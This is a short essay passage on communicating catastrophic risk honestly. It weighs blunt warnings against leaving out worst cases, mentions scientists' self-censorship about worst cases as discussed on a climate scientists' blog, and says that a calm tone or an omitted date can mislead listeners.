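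Blunt warnings can mislead too. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% shouldn't tell an audience that everyone will die, even to get their attention. Leaving out the worst case is no safer. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, discusses why scientists find worst cases hard to write about, including that it is difficult to know which are plausible and that scientists may censor themselves. If scientists do censor themselves, the public will hear about worst cases mainly from people who are less careful.

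The specific version of the warning could also mislead. Listeners might take its calm tone to mean that the speaker isn't very worried, and leaving out a date might hide the speaker's belief that little time remains. A speaker who expects a catastrophe by 2030 can reasonably leave the date out of a short warning, but should give it, with a probability, when anyone asks how soon.
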